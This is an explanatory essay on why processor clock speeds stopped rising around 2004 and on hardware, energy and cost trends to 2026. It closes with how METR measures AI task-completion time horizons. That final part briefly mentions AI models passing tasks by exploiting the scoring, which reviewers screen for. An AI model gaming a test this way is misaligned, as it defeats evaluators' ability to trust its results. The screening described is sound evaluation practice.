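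Clock speeds stopped rising and power scaling ended because the current through a switched-off transistor does not shrink along with the voltage, an exception to the scaling rules that Dennard's team had noted in 1974.

### Why off-current rises so steeply

A transistor's gate controls the height of an energy barrier between the source and the drain. Electrons in warm silicon have a range of energies, so even when the transistor is off, a few have enough to cross the barrier. Their share falls exponentially as the barrier gets higher. At room temperature, the National Research Council explains, each extra 26 millivolts of barrier cuts the current by slightly less than a factor of three. This is why a tenfold change in current requires at least 60 millivolts. The 26 millivolts is an electron's thermal energy expressed as a voltage.

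In real transistors, only part of a change in gate voltage reaches the barrier, which raises the step to about 80 millivolts. Working chips also run hot, which raises it further, to about 100 millivolts at 100 °C.

Lowering the threshold voltage by 100 millivolts raises off-current by a factor of 10^(100/60), or 46, in an ideal transistor at room temperature. The increase is 18-fold in a real transistor at the same temperature and tenfold in a real one at 100 °C. The hot transistor has the smallest increase, but it leaks the most to begin with. With a threshold of 0.3 volts, its off-current is a thousandth of the current at threshold, compared with about a 5,600th for the real transistor at room temperature.

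When threshold voltages were around 0.8 volts, leakage was so small that designers could let it grow many times over without noticeable effect. In a 2007 retrospective, Bohr put the growth over thirty years at more than a thousandfold, from below 10⁻¹⁰ amperes per micrometre of transistor width to above 10⁻⁷. This agrees with Borkar's 1999 projection, which started from 10⁻⁹ amperes per micrometre in the 0.25-micrometre generation and assumed a fivefold rise per generation, giving 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ three generations later.

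Taur (2002), in *CMOS design near the limit of scaling*, calculated how low the threshold voltage could go. For a chip with 100 million transistors, he allowed an average leakage current of a few times 10⁻⁸ amperes per switched-off transistor, or a few amperes for the whole chip. That requires a threshold of at least about 0.2 volts at 100 °C. With a 1-volt supply, three amperes of leakage produce three watts of heat. Lowering the threshold by 100 millivolts would raise this to 30 watts, and lowering it by another 100 millivolts would raise it to 300 watts.

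### Why the supply voltage stopped falling

A fixed threshold would not have mattered so much if designers could have kept lowering the supply voltage. But a transistor's current is roughly proportional to the difference between the supply voltage V and the threshold voltage V_t. Since a circuit's delay is the charge it must move divided by the current,

delay ∝ V / (V − V_t).

With a threshold of 0.3 volts, lowering the supply from 1.2 volts to 0.8 lengthens the delay by 20 percent. The delay is 50 percent longer at 0.6 volts than at 1.2, and three times as long at 0.4 volts.

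The alternative is to lower the supply and threshold voltages together, following Dennard's rules. The table shows the effect on an imaginary chip with a fixed design and clock frequency. The threshold is always a quarter of the supply voltage, so the circuits stay about equally fast. Switching power falls with the square of the supply voltage, while off-current rises tenfold for each 100-millivolt cut in the threshold.

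| Supply voltage | Threshold voltage | Switching power | Leakage power | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 V | 0.4 V | 80 W | 1 W | 81 W |
| 1.2 V | 0.3 V | 45 W | 7.5 W | 52.5 W |
| 0.8 V | 0.2 V | 20 W | 50 W | 70 W |

The first voltage cut saves 28.5 watts, but the second raises total power by 17.5 watts because it saves 25 watts of switching power and adds 42.5 watts of leakage. In 2006 Dennard and colleagues wrote that fast chips had reached this point in the 90-nanometre generation, with supply voltages of 1 to 1.2 volts. Lowering both voltages again would have raised total power for the same performance.

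Horowitz and colleagues had described the change a year earlier as one from scaling to optimization. Designers used to get their voltages from the scaling rules, but now they had to choose the pair of voltages that used the least energy at the speed they wanted. At the best choice, leakage is about 30 percent of switching power, but energy changes by less than 10 percent as that share varies from 20 to 100 percent. Much of the increase in leakage was deliberate, because a chip with less leakage would have needed a higher supply voltage to run as fast and would have used more power overall.

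Their calculation for a simple 90-nanometre circuit at 80 °C also shows that the threshold voltage could fall little further. For any supply between 0.7 and 1 volt, the best threshold was between 0.18 and 0.19 volts, close to the minimum that Taur had derived from a leakage budget. At 1 volt, a small gain in performance required about 60 times as much energy as the same gain at 0.55 volts.

Manufacturing variation raised energy use further. Dennard and colleagues reported a tenfold spread in leakage among chips of the same design, which corresponds to a difference of about 100 millivolts in threshold voltage. Designers had to set the threshold high enough for the leakiest chips and the supply voltage high enough for the slowest. Without the spread, a chip could have done the same work at the same speed with about half the energy.

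Horowitz and colleagues date the stall in supply voltage to the 130-nanometre generation, which Intel reached in 2001. If voltage does not fall, power density doubles with each generation, so a designer limited to the old power level can use only half of the new chip's circuits, each running 1.4 times as fast. Each generation then brings a gain of 1.4 times, compared with about 2.7 times under Dennard's rules.

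Cooling the silicon would have reduced leakage, but for most computers the equipment and the electricity to run it would have cost far more than the gain was worth. The National Research Council expected transistors made from carbon nanotubes or graphene to have the same limit, because they also usually work by raising and lowering an energy barrier.

### The gate insulator

Chip makers also had trouble with the insulator under the gate. It has to get thinner as the transistor shrinks, or the gate loses some control of the channel to the drain. Dennard's large transistor of 1974 had an insulator 100 nanometres thick. According to slides by Borkar, the insulator in Intel's 90-nanometre generation was 1.2 nanometres of silicon dioxide, about five atomic layers.

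Electrons can cross a layer this thin by quantum tunnelling, even without the energy to go over the barrier. The resulting current rises exponentially as the layer gets thinner, and lowering the voltage barely reduces it. Taur estimated that a chip has about 0.1 square centimetres of active gate area and can tolerate about 10 amperes per square centimetre, or one ampere in total. By that standard, the insulator could not be thinner than 1.0 to 1.5 nanometres, so Intel was already at the limit.

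A thicker insulator with a higher permittivity could solve this problem. The gate's control depends on its capacitance, which is proportional to the insulator's permittivity divided by its thickness. A material with five times the permittivity of silicon dioxide can therefore be five times as thick and give the gate the same control, and electrons are much less likely to tunnel through the thicker layer. Engineers had worked on such materials since the mid-1990s, and Intel began selling chips that used one in 2007. Intel had expected the material to cut gate leakage more than a hundredfold.

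The new insulator did not change the thermal energy of electrons, so the limit on the threshold voltage remained. Clock speeds did not return to their old growth rate after 2007, which suggests that the insulator had not been the main obstacle. Horowitz and colleagues had already found that in most 2005 devices, most leakage came through the channel.

### The Pentium 4

Intel launched the Pentium 4 in November 2000 with a long pipeline designed for high clock speeds. In August 2001, when the chip had just reached 2 GHz, Intel executive Paul Otellini demonstrated a 3.5 GHz prototype and said the design should reach 10 GHz during its lifetime (Grevstad, 2001, *Intel Demos 3.5GHz Pentium 4*). Intel repeated the 10 GHz figure at a conference in early 2002 and showed a chip running at 4.7 GHz later that year.

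The table uses clock speeds and SPEC integer scores collected by AnandTech. The growth rates are calculated over the period from November 2002 to early 2005, taken as two and a quarter years.

| | November 2000 | November 2002 | Early 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock frequency | 1.5 GHz | 3.06 GHz | 3.8 GHz |
| Growth per year since previous date | | 43% | 10% |
| SPEC integer score | 560 | 1,167 | 1,666 |
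| Growth per year since previous date | | 44% | 17% |

Until 2002, performance grew almost exactly as fast as clock frequency. After that, performance growth slowed less than clock frequency growth, partly because the later chip had larger on-chip memories and better branch prediction.

The 3.8 GHz chip used up to 115 watts. Estimates of the share lost to leakage ranged from 35 to 50 percent, or 40 to 58 watts, which leaves 57 to 75 watts for switching. *Challenges and Opportunities in Continuing Moore's Law* (Borkar, 2003) gives about 75 watts for a 3.2 GHz Pentium 4 running at 1.4 volts. Between the 3.2 GHz chip and the 3.8 GHz chip, clock frequency rose by 19 percent and power by about 53 percent, and leakage could account for most of the increase in power.

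Leakage took 35 to 50 percent of total power, equivalent to 54 to 100 percent of switching power, which was within the range that Horowitz and colleagues considered nearly optimal. The problem was total power, which left too little room for a faster clock.

*AnandTech's 10GHz by 2005 running at < 1 volt* predicted that the Pentium 4 design would reach 8 to 10 GHz on a 0.07-micrometre process, with a supply of about 0.85 volts. The forecast was reasonable if voltages kept falling, but without that drop a 10 GHz chip would use too much power to be practical. By the formula for switching power, a 75-watt, 3.2 GHz chip shrunk from 0.13 to 0.07 micrometres and run at 10 GHz would use about 47 watts at 0.85 volts, but about 126 watts if the supply stayed at 1.4 volts. These figures leave out leakage and any added transistors, and they assume that the circuits could run at 10 GHz.

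In May 2004, Intel cancelled Tejas, the planned successor to the Pentium 4, and Jayhawk, a related server chip. An Intel spokesman told eWeek that faster progress on dual-core processors, which put two processors on one chip, had made both unnecessary. R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors* instead pointed to power consumption and the difficulty of making high-frequency chips on the 90-nanometre process. Power is the better explanation, because Intel also cancelled a 4 GHz Pentium 4 that was only 5 percent faster than the version on sale. Markov (2014), in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, writes that a 4 GHz chip Intel dropped in 2004 would have needed awkward cooling.

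### Physics or a bad design?

AnandTech blamed the design more than the physics, concluding that Intel had lengthened the pipeline too far and too quickly and that better materials would keep leakage under control. There was good evidence that the Pentium 4 wasted power. Borkar reported that Intel's laptop processor, at 1.6 to 1.7 GHz, matched the integer performance of a 2.4 GHz Pentium 4 while using 22 watts instead of 60 to 70. AMD's competing Athlon 64 had much less trouble with leakage, though it had only 15 percent fewer transistors than the last Pentium 4s (106 million against 125 million).

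A poor design can explain why Intel had to stop so abruptly, but other companies' clock speeds stalled too. In the National Research Council's charts of many processors, clock frequency and chip power both rose exponentially for years and then flattened at about the same time. The Council thought IBM's 4.7 GHz Power 6 might be an exception. No processor on the power chart used more than about 130 watts, which the Council gives as the limit for air cooling. Transistor counts kept rising, and the Pentium 4's count nearly tripled between 2000 and 2004.

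The 130-watt limit was partly economic. Liquid cooling can remove more heat, but buyers of ordinary desktop computers would not have paid for it. The power limit alone did not determine the clock frequency, since designers could have used fewer transistors and run them faster. They had little reason to, because a faster clock by then added much less performance for the power it used.

Designers had also reached the practical limit of shortening pipeline stages. Engineers measure a clock cycle in gate delays, the time one simple circuit takes to switch, to separate speed gains due to design from those due to faster transistors. According to the Council, a cycle lasted 60 to 90 gate delays in the late 1980s and only 12 to 25 in 2003 and 2004. Dividing the work further added little performance and used more power, so designers began to make cycles longer again. This source of growth would have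 ended in the mid-2000s even if voltages had kept falling. If they had, clock speeds would have kept rising with transistor speed, at perhaps half to two-thirds of their earlier pace, based on Ekman and colleagues' figures for 1996 to 2004.

### Two slower cores instead of one fast one

Companies could fit more transistors on a chip but could not increase its power use, so they put several cores on each chip. IT World Canada reported that Intel had brought its dual-core designs forward by 12 to 18 months and planned to move all its processor lines to them by the end of 2005.

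A slower core uses less energy for each instruction. After adjusting for improvements in manufacturing, power consumption from Intel's 486 to the Pentium 4 rose in proportion to performance raised to an exponent of 1.73. With the same adjustment, the Pentium 4 was about six times as fast as the 486 and used 23 times the power, so each instruction took about four times as much energy.

By the same relationship, a designer who replaces one core with two slower ones and keeps total power the same can run each at 0.5^(1/1.73), or 67 percent, of the original speed. Together the two cores do 34 percent more work in the same time if the work divides evenly between them, but a program that can use only one core runs a third slower.

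Borkar made a similar case from transistor counts. By the square-root rule, doubling the logic in one processor gives only about 40 percent more performance, but using the same transistors for a second processor could give 70 to 80 percent. However, programmers had to rewrite many existing programs to use more than one core, whereas a faster clock had sped up those programs without any changes. AnandTech objected that only a small range of applications would easily achieve the promised gains.

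### Who had warned of it

Engineers had published the main facts years in advance. *CMOS scaling for high performance and low power* (Davari, Dennard and Shahidi, 1995) gave designers a guide to the next ten years, centred on the choice of supply voltage. According to *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, an online review of the forecasts, the paper discussed both the threshold voltage and tunnelling, and expected neither to cause much trouble before 2004. This was a very good estimate. The paper assumed a new process generation every three years, which would have put the 130-nanometre generation in about 2004. The trouble began with that generation, which arrived two or three years early.

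In 1999 Borkar projected that, if trends in clock frequency, chip size and voltage continued, a chip's power would rise from 100 watts that year to about 2,000 watts in 2010, or to about 10,000 if voltages stopped falling. Intel's chips had already passed the power density of a kitchen hot plate. In February 2001 Pat Gelsinger, who ran processor architecture at Intel, warned that if trends continued, chips would match the heat of a nuclear reactor by about 2010 and that of the sun's surface five years later (The Register, *Intel touts Alpha, IBM designs to beat 'hotter than reactor' chips*, 2001). He named multiple cores as one remedy.

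Warnings about supply voltage became more specific as the limit approached. Intel slides by Rusu (2001) showed it falling to about 0.85 of its previous value each generation, instead of 0.7. At that rate, power density would rise by almost half each generation even if clock speeds rose no faster than transistor speeds. In 2002, Taur put the minimum supply voltage at about 1 volt, and in October 2003 Borkar wrote that voltages would have to stop falling once leakage reached about half of total power.

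Most of these warnings were not predictions that clock speeds would stop rising. In 1999 Borkar recommended making chips smaller and continuing to lower supply and threshold voltages, despite the extra leakage. In a 2003 article he still projected active power by assuming that clock frequency would rise by about 40 percent per generation, although he also argued for multiple cores. The trends clearly could not all continue, but physics did not determine whether chip makers would limit chip size, transistor counts or clock frequency, or pay for better cooling.

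### Who had extrapolated past it

Intel issued both the warnings and some of the boldest forecasts. In June 2001, four months after Gelsinger's talk, Intel (2001) announced an experimental transistor with structures 20 nanometres across. It said that such transistors would allow billion-transistor processors to run at nearly 20 GHz on less than 1 volt in about 2007. The forecast relied on how fast individual transistors switched in the laboratory, which did not show that a billion of them could switch that fast together without overheating.

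The industry's shared roadmap was too optimistic about clock speeds and too pessimistic about shrinking transistors. Markov reports that the roadmap first predicted 10 GHz processors for the 45-nanometre generation, but actual chips ran at 3 to 4 GHz. The 1999 edition also warned of a "Red Brick Wall", a set of problems without known solutions that could block further shrinking by 2005. The 2001 edition changed the possible date to 2003. Transistors kept shrinking with the help of new materials, while clock speeds stalled.

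### How much notice the trend line gave

Nothing in the record of clock speeds through 2002 suggested that their growth was about to end. Between 2000 and 2002 they grew 43 percent a year, slightly faster than a doubling every two years. Someone who extended that trend in November 2002 would have predicted 6.8 GHz for early 2005 and 10 GHz for the spring of 2006. In October 2003 the best Pentium 4 in Borkar's article ran at 3.2 GHz, only 5 percent faster than the chip of the previous November. That was a clear departure from the trend, but a single slow year could also have been a delay in moving to the next manufacturing process.

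The date when performance growth slowed is less clear. Ekman and colleagues found a slowdown since 1996, whereas other estimates show hardly any before 2004.

Rising power use was the clearest warning sign, because it was approaching a known limit, but it was not a reliable guide to timing. Borkar projected in 1999 that power would grow by about 31 percent a year and pass 130 watts in about 2000. Desktop chips still used less than that in early 2005, because designers had found ways to save power, such as stopping the clock in idle parts of the chip. A forecaster who knew the right limit and extended the right trend would still have expected the stop about three years too early.

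## 2007 to 2026: what kept improving after clock speeds stopped

After clock speeds stalled, the number of transistors per chip kept growing exponentially, although density grew more slowly from about 2014. The energy a transistor needs to switch also kept falling, but at about half the old yearly rate. Cost per transistor stopped falling around 2012. Single sequential programs sped up by less than 10 percent a year, but work that programmers could split into many parallel parts sped up much more, especially the matrix arithmetic used in AI.

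### Slower shrinking and larger chips

*Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data* (Sun, Bohm Agostini and colleagues, 2019) compared 4,031 processors and graphics chips released since 2000. Transistor counts were still rising exponentially, but smaller transistors no longer accounted for all of the rise. The largest graphics chips were also growing in area, while processors had stopped doing so by about 2005.

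In July 2015 Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, said that the company's last two changes of manufacturing process suggested a cadence "closer to 2½ years than two" (Higginbotham, 2015, *Intel’s tweaking Moore’s Law, like Moore’s Law still matters*). In the fuller statement in DV Hardware's *Intel admits 10nm is delayed, confirms 14nm Kaby Lake*, he compared the change with Moore's 1975 revision. The comparison is generous to Intel, because Moore forecast a slowdown before his data showed one, whereas Intel was describing delays that had already happened. Intel planned to fill the gap with a third family of 14-nanometre processors in late 2016.

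Doubling every 2.5 years means growing 32 percent a year, or 16-fold in a decade, compared with 32-fold when doubling every two years. Intel later presented density gains of 2.7-fold every three and a half years, according to TOP500, a website that ranks supercomputers. That is a doubling every 2.4 years, close to the 2.5-year figure.

If density doubles every 2.5 years and transistor counts are to double every two, chip area has to supply the remaining tenth of a doubling a year, which means doubling every ten years. But a printing machine can expose only a limited area at once, and chips from Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, had often come close to that limit. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, describe how Nvidia began joining two pieces of silicon in one package in 2024. They treat the pair as one processor,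 as Sun and colleagues did with similar AMD products. Counts of "transistors per chip" therefore now depend partly on whether joined pieces are counted as one chip or two.

Large chips also need to tolerate defects. Nvidia's GH100 design has 18,432 arithmetic cores, but the products based on it use 16,896 or 14,592. Nvidia can disable between 8 and 21 percent of the cores on each chip and still sell it, so one bad component no longer spoils the whole chip, as it could in 1965.

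Transistors also needed new shapes. After introducing a new gate insulator in 2007, manufacturers raised the channel into a fin, with the gate covering three sides. In the newest generations, the gate surrounds the channel completely. Both designs restore some of the control a gate loses when the channel is short, which reduces leakage. They made further shrinking possible, but voltages still couldn't fall at the old rate because neither design lowers the minimum subthreshold slope.

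Not every circuit still shrinks. Or-Bach, who runs a company that develops three-dimensional chips, writes that the standard on-chip memory cell stopped shrinking at the 5-nanometre generation. Such cells supplied most of the transistors in chips like the Itanium 2. (The names of generations are no longer a guide to size either. Shape of Code dates their turn into marketing labels to about 2014.)

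### More cores, but only slightly faster ones

In *KHARMA*, a paper on software for simulating black holes, Prather (2024) fitted trends to PassMark, a public collection of processor test results. Since 2008, single-core scores have grown by 0.12 doublings a year, which is 9 percent a year, or one doubling every eight years. Whole-processor scores have grown by 0.40 doublings a year, or 32 percent. The difference of 0.28 doublings a year comes mostly from additional cores.

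Prather attributes the single-core gains mainly to more instructions per clock cycle. *Performance Characterization of SPEC CPU 2026 on AMD EPYC 9755 Processor* (2026) reports an average of 2.9 instructions per cycle on the newest SPEC integer tests. The National Research Council had put processors of around 2010 at slightly more than one instruction per cycle for many programs. The programs differ, so the comparison is rough, but a gain of about 2.5 times in 14 years is close to Prather's rate.

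Rupp attributes most of the later improvement in SPEC's integer scores to compilers that automatically spread a program's work over parallel hardware, so some of the measured gain isn't single-thread performance.

Extra cores help only with work that can run in parallel. If a share s of a program's running time is sequential, and the rest divides evenly among n equally fast cores, then

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n).

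This is Amdahl's law. With s at 10 percent, 8 cores make the program 4.7 times as fast and 64 cores make it 8.8 times as fast. No number of cores can make it more than 10 times as fast, because the sequential tenth still takes the same amount of time. The formula overstates the speedup for a chip with a power limit, since running more cores usually means running each one more slowly.

After twenty years of multicore processors, several programs in the 2026 SPEC integer suite for measuring the speed of single tasks are still largely sequential, though the suite has many more parallel programs than the 2017 version. Some of the sequential programs come from fields where parallel algorithms are hard to find.

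### Energy: what was left without voltage scaling

Energy per operation shows most clearly how losing one contribution changes a rate. Shape of Code fits two exponential trends to the energy a transistor uses each time it switches. Energy first falls as e^(−0.52t) and later as e^(−0.22t), with t in years. The halving times are

ln 2 / 0.52 = 1.3 years, and ln 2 / 0.22 = 3.2 years.

Ten years at the first rate cuts the energy 180-fold, and ten years at the second cuts it ninefold.

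The end of voltage scaling roughly explains how far the rate fell. Under Dennard's rules, switching energy (C × V²) falls about 2.7-fold per generation, or at a rate of 0.50 a year if a generation takes two years. If voltage stays constant, only capacitance falls, by a factor of 1.4 per generation, and the rate is 0.17. Both rates are close to the fitted values. The match with the first is partly luck, because early generations took three years and manufacturers kept to 5 volts for four of them. The second fitted rate is slightly faster than 0.17, as expected if voltages were still falling slowly.

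*Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) describes the same situation today, in which voltage scaling has effectively ended but capacitance is still falling. In its simulations, a current transistor with a surrounding gate has a switching energy of 30 to 50 attojoules (an attojoule is 10⁻¹⁸ joules).

The best-known efficiency trend for whole computers comes from the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey, who found that computations per joule had doubled about every 1.57 years. This is slower than the transistor's 1.3 years, perhaps because wires and memory also use energy. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Koomey's trend is now flattening as machines approach the minimum energy per operation for current technology, which it puts at about 100 femtojoules (100,000 attojoules).

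That is enough energy for 2,000 to 3,300 transistor switches. The floor therefore depends on how many switches an operation needs, and designers can lower it by making operations simpler. The thermodynamic minimum for erasing one bit at room temperature is 0.003 attojoules, less than a ten-thousandth of what a transistor now uses to switch. At the current rate of decline, transistors would take more than 40 years to reach it.

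Supercomputers show the same underlying rate, although their total performance hides it. Prather found that the average machine among the 500 fastest improved at 0.88 doublings a year until 2013 and at 0.49 afterwards. Power use per machine grew at 0.56 doublings a year from 2008 to 2013, then at 0.14. Subtracting power from performance leaves 0.32 doublings a year in the first period and 0.35 in the second. Efficiency didn't slow down at all. Performance growth fell because average power had passed about a megawatt, where electricity can cost more than the machine, and owners stopped increasing it so quickly. (Only some owners reported their power use, so the exact split is uncertain.)

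| Measure | Change per year | Doubling or halving time |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per transistor switch, before the slowdown | −41% | 1.3 years |
| Energy per transistor switch, after it | −20% | 3.2 years |
| Computations per joule, Koomey | +56% | 1.57 years |
| Supercomputer performance per watt, 2008 to 2013 | +25% | 3.1 years |
| Supercomputer performance per watt, after 2013 | +27% | 2.9 years |
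| Graphics processors' performance per watt, to 2019 | +19 to 26% | 3 to 4 years |
| Nvidia's top datacenter chips, 16-bit performance per watt, 2007 to 2025 | +55% | 1.57 years |

The graphics figures for 2019 come from Sun and colleagues, and the last row comes from Del Sozzo and colleagues. Three different measures improved about as fast as transistors did. Nvidia's AI chips improved twice as fast, so something other than better transistors must account for about half of their doublings.

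### Dark silicon

Engineers call the part of a chip that must stay off because of the power limit "dark silicon". In *Power Challenges May End the Multicore Era* (2013), Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues asked how much of a chip this would be. They combined projections for transistors with measurements of existing processor cores, then searched 800 chip designs for the best one for each of 12 highly parallel programs.

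In their conservative projection, a given core's power fell to 0.22 of its original value over five generations, from 45 to 8 nanometres, while its speed rose 34 percent. A chip with 32 copies of that core would use about 7 times the original power (32 × 0.22), so only a seventh of the cores could run at full speed within the original power budget. Designers can do better by choosing simpler cores or slower clocks, but even in the best designs up to half of an 8-nanometre chip might be dark.

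Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues projected a ten-year speed-up of 3.7-fold on conservative assumptions and 7.9-fold on those of the industry roadmap, compared with 32-fold if performance had doubled every generation. They call the shortfalls 28-fold and 24-fold, but they got those numbers by subtracting each projection from 32. Dividing instead shows that the projections fall short by factors of about 8.6 and 4.

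The conservative transistor assumptions were more accurate than the roadmap's. They imply that switching energy falls to 0.24 × 0.84², or 0.17, of its starting value in ten years, a decline of 16 percent a year. The roadmap's figures imply 29 percent, and Shape of Code's fit gives 20 percent. But the forecast for whole processors was too low if PassMark is a fair guide, since its scores grew 32 percent a year, or 16-fold in a decade. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues used different tests, however, and held chip size and power constant, which manufacturers did not.

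In 2011 the National Research Council also expected multicore chips to run into whole-chip power limits within a few years. It suggested circuits specialised for particular applications or algorithms, and the industry has roughly followed that direction.

### Graphics processors and AI accelerators

An ordinary processor core uses much of its area and energy to predict branches, reorder instructions and support a large instruction set. A graphics processor, or GPU, leaves out most of this circuitry and uses the space for arithmetic. Its many small cores apply the same instruction to different data, which suits graphics and matrix multiplication, the main operation in AI models.

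Nvidia specialised further in 2017 with tensor cores, which do only matrix arithmetic. An ordinary GPU core performs one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle. The first tensor core performed 64 of each per cycle, enough to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices and add a third. In 2016 Nvidia had introduced hardware for 16-bit numbers, which hold fewer digits than the usual 32-bit ones but need less silicon and half the memory. Together, the two changes raised 16-bit performance about tenfold.

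Del Sozzo and colleagues fitted trends to 102 Nvidia datacenter GPUs released from 2007 to 2025. Peak 16-bit performance per chip grew 62 percent a year, doubling every 1.43 years. For the best chip of each year, it grew 69 percent. Subtracting doublings gives a rough breakdown of that 69 percent, in the style of Moore's 1975 analysis:

| Source of growth in the top chips | Growth per year | Doublings per year |
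|---|---|---|
| Less energy per transistor switch | 25% | 0.32 |
| Shorter numbers and specialised circuits (remainder) | 25% | 0.32 |
| More power per chip | 9% | 0.12 |
| Total | 69% | 0.75 |

The doublings don't add up exactly because of rounding. The first row uses Shape of Code's later trend, which may not cover exactly the same years. The remainder, like Moore's "cleverness", also includes any error in the other rows. The performance figures are theoretical peaks at a clock speed the chips cannot sustain for long.

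Later growth in chip power shows that the earlier limit depended partly on what buyers would pay for. Desktop processors had stopped at about 130 watts, and Sun and colleagues found high-end GPUs stuck near 300 watts in 2019, but Nvidia's B300 of 2025 is rated at 1,100 watts.

Extra arithmetic units probably contributed more to GPU improvement up to 2019 than higher clock frequency, which Sun and colleagues call the most important cause. GPU clocks had room to rise because they started at only about 600 MHz, but reaching 1.8 GHz was a threefold increase, or 1.6 doublings. Sun and colleagues' own figures for efficiency and power suggest that performance doubled between four and five times over a similar period.

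Estimates of the overall rate differ a good deal. An earlier study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found that performance doubled every 2.3 years and performance per watt every 3.0. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that performance per watt doubled every two years. Del Sozzo and colleagues attribute the difference between their estimate of performance growth and Epoch's partly to Epoch's wider range of chips and partly to its separate trends for tensor cores and ordinary cores. Their own pooled trend includes the jump when tensor cores arrived. Including that jump is right for measuring what buyers gained, but a forecaster who extends the trend assumes more jumps of the same kind.

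"Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is the extreme case. Nvidia reported a 1,000-fold gain between a 2016 chip and a 2024 one, or ten doublings in eight years. About two of those doublings come from comparing the 2016 chip's speed on 16-bit numbers with the 2024 chip's speed on 4-bit numbers, since halving the length of a number usually doubles the speed. Another doubling comes from assuming that half the values are zero and that the chip can skip them. Designers can halve the length of the numbers only twice more, from 4 bits to 1.

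Specialised chips have two other limits. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which data reaches the chip, has grown about 23 percent a year. In the top chips, 16-bit performance per unit of bandwidth grew 30 percent a year, so by 2025 a chip had to do more than 100 times as much arithmetic on each byte it fetched as in 2007 to avoid waiting for data. Specialisation also leaves less chip area for other uses. The B300 has so few 64-bit units that Del Sozzo and colleagues leave it out of their trend for high-precision arithmetic, which many scientific programs need. They doubt that the overall rates will last, because shorter numbers and multiple pieces of silicon may soon bring diminishing returns.

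### Transistors stopped getting cheaper, but computation did not

Cost per transistor once fell by 20 to 30 percent a year, according to TechInsights' *Scaling Turns Into More-Than-Moore*, which is about the rate expected if it halved with each two- or three-year generation. Or-Bach argued in 2014 that the decline had ended at 28 nanometres, a generation that entered mass production in about 2012. He had a commercial interest in saying so, but Milind Shah of Google came to the same conclusion at a 2023 conference, where he said the cost had stayed flat from one generation to the next, though Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* describes his data as showing a rise since 2012.

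Transistors may cost considerably more in the newest generations. *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* (Bajarin, 2026) models the cost of large AI chips made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. It estimates that a billion transistors cost about $5.40 in TSMC's 5-nanometre generation and about $11 in A16, three generations later. Bajarin is more confident of the direction than of the amounts, which rest on estimates of wafer prices, yields and density. By Flamm's equation, if transistors shrank and their cost still doubled, the cost of processing each square millimetre must have more than doubled. One reason is that manufacturers cannot reuse much of their old equipment to build transistors with surrounding gates.

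Buyers of AI chips still got more for their money each year. Epoch AI divided the total performance of the chips sold in each quarter by what buyers spent on them, adjusted for inflation. From early 2023 to the end of 2025, performance per dollar grew 49 percent a year (with a 90 percent range of 36 to 66 percent), doubling every 1.7 years. The measure multiplies operations per second by the length of the numbers, so using shorter numbers does not by itself raise the result. In Del Sozzo and colleagues' study of Nvidia's chips since 2007, 16-bit performance per dollar grew 41 percent a year, not adjusted for inflation, though they could not find prices for about a third of the chips.

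Growth was uneven. Epoch found only 6 percent a year up to mid-2024, then roughly a doubling each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Three years is too short to establish a rate when one new product can change it this much, but a longer comparison gives a similar rate. Nvidia's GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as its 2016 P100 and has 200 times the performance. Performance per dollar therefore rose 37-fold in about nine years, also a doubling every 1.7 years.

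Designers achieved this by getting more arithmetic out of each transistor. Cheaper transistors cannot explain it, because cost per transistor was flat or rising. The gains depend on customers having the right kind of arithmetic to do.

### What buyers lost

After 2004, a new computer rarely made an old program much faster, because most of the gains required new software. Prather wrote the black-hole code from scratch. A fast program for ordinary processors already existed, but adapting it to GPUs would have meant rewriting much of it. With the new code, simulations that had needed 10 to 20 ordinary machines could run on a single GPU. Scientists also had no standard language for GPU programs, so code written for one company's chips might need more work to run on another's.

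Fewer than 10 percent of the 500 fastest supercomputers used GPUs in 2013. By November 2023 about 30 percent did, and they supplied half of the combined computing power of all 500.

At the single-core rate of 0.12 doublings a year, an unmodified sequential program would have run about 3.5 times as fast in 2023 as in 2008. If the 50 percent annual growth typical before 2004 had continued, it would have run more than 400 times as fast.

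## AI's measured rates as of late 2026

AI models run on parallel arithmetic, which kept getting cheaper after 2007. By November 2026, the length of software task that the best models could complete was doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with about every six and a half months over 2019 to 2025. The cost of reaching a given test score was falling about 13-fold a year. But the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, one of the main inputs to these abilities, has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing about sixfold in 2023.

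Moore could count the components on a chip, but AI ability has no comparable unit. Any growth rate for it therefore depends on the scale chosen, and much of the dispute about AI's rates is about those scales.

### Ability measured in human working time

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a task by how long it takes a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model spends on them, which is usually several times shorter.

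METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable timing, it uses an estimate. The model then attempts each task six times, with software that lets it run programs and see the results. Reviewers look for runs in which the model passed by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. Finally, METR fits a curve of the form

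chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time for a task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. To get a doubling time, METR plots the horizons of the best models against their release dates on a logarithmic axis and fits a straight line.

A model with a 50 percent success rate on tasks of a given length can still consistently succeed or fail on individual tasks. GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

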